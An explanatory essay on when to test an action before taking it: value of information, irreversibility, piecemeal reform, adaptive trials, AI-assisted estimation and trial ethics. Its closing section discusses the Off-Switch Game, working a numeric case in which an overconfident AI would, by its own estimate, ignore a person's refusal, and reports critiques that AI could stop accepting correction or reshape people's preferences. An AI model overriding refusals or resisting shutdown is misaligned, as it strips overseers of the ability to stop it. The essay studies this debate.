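No forecast of an action's effects on people is certain. Someone who receives a forecast can take the action, test it first, or leave things as they are. A test is worth running only if the result could change whether they take the action.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose a town is considering a programme that will do 100 units of good for each person if it works and 150 units of harm if it backfires. A forecaster puts the chance that it works at 70%. The expected value of acting now is

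0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 per person.

If the town could run a perfect test first, it would go ahead only if the test showed that the programme worked. It would gain 100 in 70% of cases and lose nothing in the rest, for an expected value of 70. The test is therefore worth up to 45 per person, all of it from avoiding the harm.

If a trustworthy AI raises the chance of success to 95%, acting now is worth 87.5 and acting after a perfect test is worth 95, so the test is worth only 7.5.

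| Chance that it works | Acting now | Acting after a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −100 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| 95% | 87.5 | 95 | 7.5 |

At 20%, a town that could not test would do nothing, so the test is worth 20 rather than 120. The test is most valuable at 60%, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. *CrashGym* (2026), a study of AI agents that experiment on simulated market crashes, also measures an experiment's value by the decision it changes.

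These values are per person, but the cost of a trial depends mostly on its size. A test worth 45 per person is worth 450,000 to a town of 10,000 people but only 9,000 to a village of 200. The village might still take part in a trial that other villages could learn from. Chou and colleagues point out that an experiment that fails to justify one programme can still show why the programme failed, which helps people choose the next one.

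### Delay, error and overconfidence

Testing takes time. Suppose the programme would run for ten years, with its effects spread evenly, and a test would take two of them. Testing first would then be worth 80% of the figures above. With a 70% chance of success, testing first is worth 56, still much better than the 25 from acting now. With a 95% chance, it is worth 76, which is worse than the 87.5 from acting now, so the town should go ahead without testing.

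Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the programme works or not. If the chance of success is 70%, a town that follows the test's result can expect

0.7 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 150 = 47,

so the test is worth 22 instead of 45. If the chance is 95%, the test is worth nothing. Even after a bad result the programme would probably work, and the town should go ahead anyway.

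All of this assumes that the 95% is right. If programmes with that forecast succeed only 80% of the time, a perfect test is worth 30 per person, four times as much as the town thought. The town can check how accurate such forecasts are by comparing many earlier ones with what happened. If an AI had given 200 similar programmes a 95% chance and 10 had failed, the true failure rate would probably be between about 2% and 8%, and a perfect test would be worth between 3 and 12 per person.

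Nobody has published a record like that for AI forecasts of whether programmes do harm. The mostly well-calibrated ranges in Vivalt's study covered few harmful effects. This lack of evidence matters most when a failure would be severe. If the programme's failure would do 1,500 units of harm per person instead of 150, a perfect test would be worth 75 units per person even at a 95% chance of success.

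### When a mistake cannot be undone

A town that can stop a bad programme after a year risks much less than one that cannot. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how this affects decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The same reasoning applies to a county deciding whether to close a village school and send its pupils to a larger one.

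Closing the school would save the equivalent of 10 units per pupil in the first year. After that, there is a 70% chance that the move would go well and be worth 100 units to each pupil, and a 30% chance that it would go badly and be worth −150. A neighbouring county has just closed a similar school, and in a year the results there will show which outcome to expect.

| | Close now | Wait a year, then decide |
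|---|---|---|
| The school could reopen | 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80 | 70 |
| The school could not reopen | 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 35 | 70 |

If the county could reopen the school, it should close it now and reverse the decision if the news is bad. Otherwise, it should wait.

Waiting a year is worth 70, because the county will know more by then. A planner who forgot about the neighbour would value waiting at only 25, which is what closing the school in a year is worth on present beliefs. The planner would then wrongly close it today, which is worth 35. Economists call the 45 difference between the two values of waiting the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a kind of tax that a planner should add to the irreversible choice to correct for ignoring what there is to learn.

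Acting now can be better than waiting, even if the action is irreversible. If closing the school saved 50 in the first year, closing it now would be worth 75, more than waiting. Delay also gains nothing if no useful information will arrive, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*. Doing nothing can be irreversible too. A government that postpones action on climate change keeps its money but cannot undo the warming, and a ten-year-old who waits two years for tutoring cannot get those years back.

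It is also unclear how often the value of waiting determines a real decision. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

The county could learn by waiting because somebody else had already acted. Fisher and Hanemann note that in other cases only the action itself produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill a few wells to find out how much oil there is. Having to act in order to learn strengthens the case for doing something now, but how much depends on how small a step would answer the question.

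### Small steps that people can correct

Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, thought governments should mostly take small steps, which he called piecemeal social engineering. A government that changes one thing at a time can compare the result with what it expected and undo the change if it was a mistake. If it remakes a whole society at once, so many things change together that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

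Popper added a political reason. A government needs a lot of power to carry out a total plan, and it will tend to silence people who object, so it won't hear the complaints that would have shown the plan was failing. An AI that managed a society according to its own forecasts could have the same problem if people found complaining useless or risky.

*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) explains why governments so seldom learn from the reforms they try. Politicians present each reform as certain to work, which makes an honest test too risky for them. Campbell wanted them to commit to a problem instead of a solution. For example, they could promise to try one policy for five years and switch to another if nothing improved.

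For "trapped" administrators who could not risk failure, Campbell offered mock advice. They should collect testimonials from grateful participants, and compare people who finished the programme with those who dropped out. Almost any programme looks good by these methods. He had more serious suggestions for administrators who wanted to know the truth:

- If a reform cannot start everywhere on the same day, let chance decide which places go first, and compare them with the places still waiting. Mexico later did this with its school grants.
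- If there are too few places for everyone who qualifies, hold a lottery.
- If the places must go to those in greatest need, set a sharp cutoff and compare people just on either side of it. The result may not apply to people far from the cutoff.

#### Actions that cannot be tried small

Some actions only make sense on a large scale. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, and it could not have tried this first with only a tenth of its drivers. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only when everyone is included, as when job seekers compete for the same jobs.

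Popper's steps could cover a whole country. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he counted a new tax or a new kind of insurance as a piecemeal experiment because the government changes one institution and leaves the rest alone. But a nationwide step has no comparison group, so it is harder to learn from.

Campbell's fallback was to compare many years before the reform with many years after it. In 1955 Connecticut had a record number of road deaths, and its governor began a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor said it had saved 40 lives.

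Campbell pointed out that the number of deaths had always varied a lot from year to year, and that the fall was only slightly larger than several others. A record year is usually followed by a lower one, whatever anyone does, because part of the record was bad luck. But deaths did not rise in any later year he examined, and he concluded that the crackdown had done some good. He also recommended comparing the results with those in similar places that had not made the change.

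According to AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, Campbell later complained that economists and decision theorists trust extrapolations from past science but fail to correct those extrapolations using the results of actual decisions. Someone who acts on an AI's forecast and never checks what happened makes the same mistake.

### Combining forecasts with trials

A forecast can help a town decide which trials to run. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where AI forecasts are most uncertain, especially where the answer could change a policy. An uncertain forecast doesn't justify a trial if every result in its range would lead to the same decision. Suppose programmes are worth their cost if they raise test scores by more than 0.05 SD. An AI forecasts a gain of 0.15 to 0.45 SD for one programme and −0.05 to 0.15 SD for another. The first range is wider, but all of it is above 0.05, so the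 town can probably go ahead. The second programme needs a trial because its range falls on both sides of 0.05.

A wide range can also mean that a programme with a modest average forecast has a small chance of a very large effect. A town that tests such a programme can drop it if it fails. In Vivalt's data, picking the top tenth of results by the optimistic end of each range instead of the average forecast would have changed between 21% and 40% of the choices, depending on the model and the sample. However, some of the width reflects the chance error expected in a trial rather than doubt about the programme.

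If a town tests only what an AI recommends, it will never discover the good programmes that the AI rejected. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend also testing a random sample of the rejected ideas, as long as they are suitable for testing on people. They describe a ladder of evidence, with simulations to screen ideas, pilots and trials for the promising ones, and longer comparisons to measure lasting effects, though not every decision needs every step. The group could not agree on whether simulated evidence can ever replace live trials. The case for replacing them is strongest where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, but errors in a simulation may also do the most damage there.

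#### Moving people to the better option during a trial

An ordinary trial assigns people to the options in fixed proportions. An adaptive trial changes the proportions as results arrive, so that fewer people get the worse option.

Suppose 1,000 people need help and two services have success rates of 60% and 50%, but nobody knows which is better. Splitting everyone evenly between the services would produce about 550 successes. If researchers instead split only the first 200 people evenly and send the other 800 to whichever service is ahead, they will choose the better one about 92% of the time. This raises the expected number of successes to about 584.

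Researchers usually shift people gradually toward the service that seems better, in case the early results were luck. This leaves fewer people in the weaker service, so the trial measures the difference between the two less precisely. People who arrive late may also differ from those who arrived early. The method is little use when results take years, because everyone has been assigned before the first result comes in.

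#### Estimating long-run effects early

Researchers can sometimes estimate a long-run effect without waiting for it. A surrogate index combines several short-term measures into a prediction of a later outcome. Say that school and tax records show that, among similar children, each extra point on a reading test at age 11 goes with $200 more in yearly earnings at age 30, and each extra day of attendance goes with $50 more. If a trial finds that tutoring raises scores by 4 points and attendance by 3 days, the estimated effect on earnings is

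4 × 200 + 3 × 50 = $950 a year.

This works only if tutoring affects earnings entirely through reading and attendance, and if the link between those measures and earnings is the same for the children in the trial as in the records. Neither is certain. If the tutoring also made children anxious about school, the index would not reflect the damage. Doctors missed the harm from the drugs in CAST in the same way, when they judged them by the heartbeat alone. Using more measures makes such a gap less likely but cannot rule it out.

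#### Correcting an AI with a small sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine many cheap predictions with a few real measurements:

estimate = average prediction for the large group + average of (actual − predicted) in the small group

Suppose a town wants to know the average reading score of its 10,000 children. An AI predicts each child's score from school records, and the predictions average 62. The town then tests 100 children chosen at random. They average 55, but the AI's predictions for them averaged 60, which is 5 points too high. Subtracting this error from 62 gives a corrected estimate of 57.

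The 100 test results alone would have given 55. The corrected figure is higher because the AI's predictions suggest that the town happened to pick slightly weaker readers than average.

The correction can also make the estimate more precise. If children's scores have a standard deviation of 15, the average of 100 tests has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 9, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.9. Without the AI, the town would have to test about 278 children to be as precise. The AI need not be accurate, but the tested children must be a random sample of the whole group.

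To estimate an intervention's effect, researchers can make the same correction separately for the people who received it and those who did not, then subtract one result from the other. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues warn in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) that bad predictions can make the estimate less precise than it would be without AI. If the predictions vary as much as the real outcomes, the estimate is less precise whenever the correlation between them is below 0.5.

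The remedy is to give the predictions less weight when they are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes this with a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the large group) + average of (actual − λ × predicted) in the small group

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary average of the test results. Arbour and colleagues show that a standard regression automatically gives a suitable value of λ. With the best λ and a correlation of r, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by 64%, but the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins would cut it by only 4%.

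The gains in real trials have mostly been modest. Arbour and colleagues found that LLMs helped most when the data included a lot of text. With ordinary tables, conventional methods could do as well or better, as four survey questions did in the Swedish vaccination trial.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reports a larger gain. It reanalyses a trial that tested whether making scientific papers free to read led to more citations. A small OpenAI model predicted from the abstracts which of two papers would be cited more. In the best case, adding these predictions to the analysis improved precision about as much as having nearly 50% more papers in the trial.

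Predictions can also help researchers detect effects on smaller groups. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, reanalysed a trial of mobile apps for depression and detected effects that other methods had missed in some groups, such as Hispanic women.

These methods still require a trial, but they let researchers run a smaller one or learn more from one of the same size. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) similarly treat predictions as extra measurements in an experiment, not as substitutes for people. They provide software to help researchers divide a budget between predictions and human participants.

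### Is it right to experiment on people?

A trial exposes some people to risk, or withholds something from them, partly for the benefit of others. Medical researchers therefore normally need participants' informed consent. They are also expected to show that it is genuinely uncertain which option is better, a condition called equipoise.

A good forecast can undermine that condition. If the town's programme has a 70% chance of working, each person in the comparison group gives up an expected benefit of 25 units. If it has a 95% chance, each gives up 87.5. So a more confident forecast makes a trial both less useful and harder to justify. But one forecaster's confidence may not settle the matter. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the justification for a trial depends on whether the community of experts is divided, not on whether a particular doctor has a preference. An AI's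 forecast should carry more weight in that judgement if the AI has a long record of accurate forecasts about similar treatments.

Consent is harder to arrange for policies. A town cannot easily change the school day for only those children whose parents agree. Campbell noted that administrators could often randomise people without their knowledge, which many people would now find troubling. A lottery for scarce places is easier to defend, because some applicants would have missed out anyway.

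#### Do people object to experiments?

*Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes a 2019 summary by Michelle Meyer and colleagues of 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects including health, education and global aid. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or giving everyone policy B, without any test, but disapproved of assigning A and B at random to find out which was better.

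In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation, that people object to an experiment because they object to one of the options it tests. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, a dessert with dairy and a dessert with peanuts are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out both at random is unacceptable to 60%.

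Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how each person would have rated the worse of the two policies. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, people liked the experiments about as much as that worse policy, with average ratings of 3.48 and 3.44. Dietvorst and colleagues thought the other two scenarios were flawed. In one, a hospital director uses posters, badges or an experiment with both to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Only the description of the experiment reveals that the director knew of two reminders and gave each doctor just one.

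Meyer's group disputed this reading. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) argued that people can object to an experiment even when they approve of every option it tests. The two sides disagree about how common this is, but each explanation can be true of some people, and the two explanations suggest different remedies. Researchers can leave out options that many people reject, and they can be open about what they don't know. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out.

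#### The untested policy is an experiment too

Defenders of trials reply that a government that imposes an untested policy on everyone is also experimenting on people. It exposes all of them to the risk, and without a comparison group it may never learn the policy's effects. The journalist Singal asks why it would be acceptable to impose a policy on a whole population but not on half of it. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, argues that organisations such as hospitals, schools and governments are often ethically obliged to experiment.

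This reply is strong when the policy will go ahead anyway. It does not justify testing something that nobody would otherwise have imposed, or withholding a treatment that experts already know is better. Investigators also still need to watch for harm during a trial and stop early if they find it, as the CAST investigators did.

### Should an AI ask before it acts?

A trial measures what an action does to people, but an AI may also be unsure what those people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues think this uncertainty can make an AI safer. They study assistance games, in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and has to learn about them from what the person says and does.

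In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues used this idea to ask when an AI would let someone switch it off. With the town's numbers, the AI thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 100 to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −150. The expected value is 25 if the AI acts at once, 0 if it switches itself off, and 70 if it proposes the action and lets the person decide, provided the person knows which value is right.

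So the AI has a reason to ask and to accept the answer, even though its only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, not to obey. The person's decision works like the town's perfect test, because the AI learns from a refusal that the action would have been a mistake.

Critics point out that the reason to defer weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and can disappear if people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the right decision only 80% of the time. An AI that is 70% sure its action is good should still defer, because deferring is worth 47 and acting is worth 25. But if the AI is 95% sure, deferring is worth 74.5 and acting is worth 87.5, so by its own calculation it should ignore a refusal.

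If the 95% is correct, ignoring the refusal is better for the person on average, but if the AI is overconfident, this is when the person most needs to be able to stop it. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that an AI can lose its reason to accept correction if its designers make mistakes in how it represents people's preferences. Yudkowsky and others have objected that an AI might eventually learn all it could from people and then have nothing to gain by listening, even if it was still uncertain.

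Supporters reply that designers can have an AI start by considering a very wide range of preferences people might have, so that it never rules out the right ones. People also keep changing, so there may always be more to learn. But if people's preferences can change, an AI could make its task easier by changing them. And people cannot always tell an AI whether something would be good for them if they have never experienced it.

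Asking people can reveal what they want, but not always which actions will achieve it. A mother can tell an AI that she wants her son to read well and enjoy his evenings, but she may not know whether tutoring would help him do either. The AI would still need a good forecast or a trial to find out.

An AI's incentive to defer depends on its own estimates, so some critics want AI systems to accept correction even when those estimates favour going ahead. Such an AI would sometimes give up a real benefit because a person wrongly refused the action. In the example, deferring loses an average of 13 units if the AI's 95% estimate is accurate, but gains an average of 22 if actions it rates at 95% succeed only 70% of the time.
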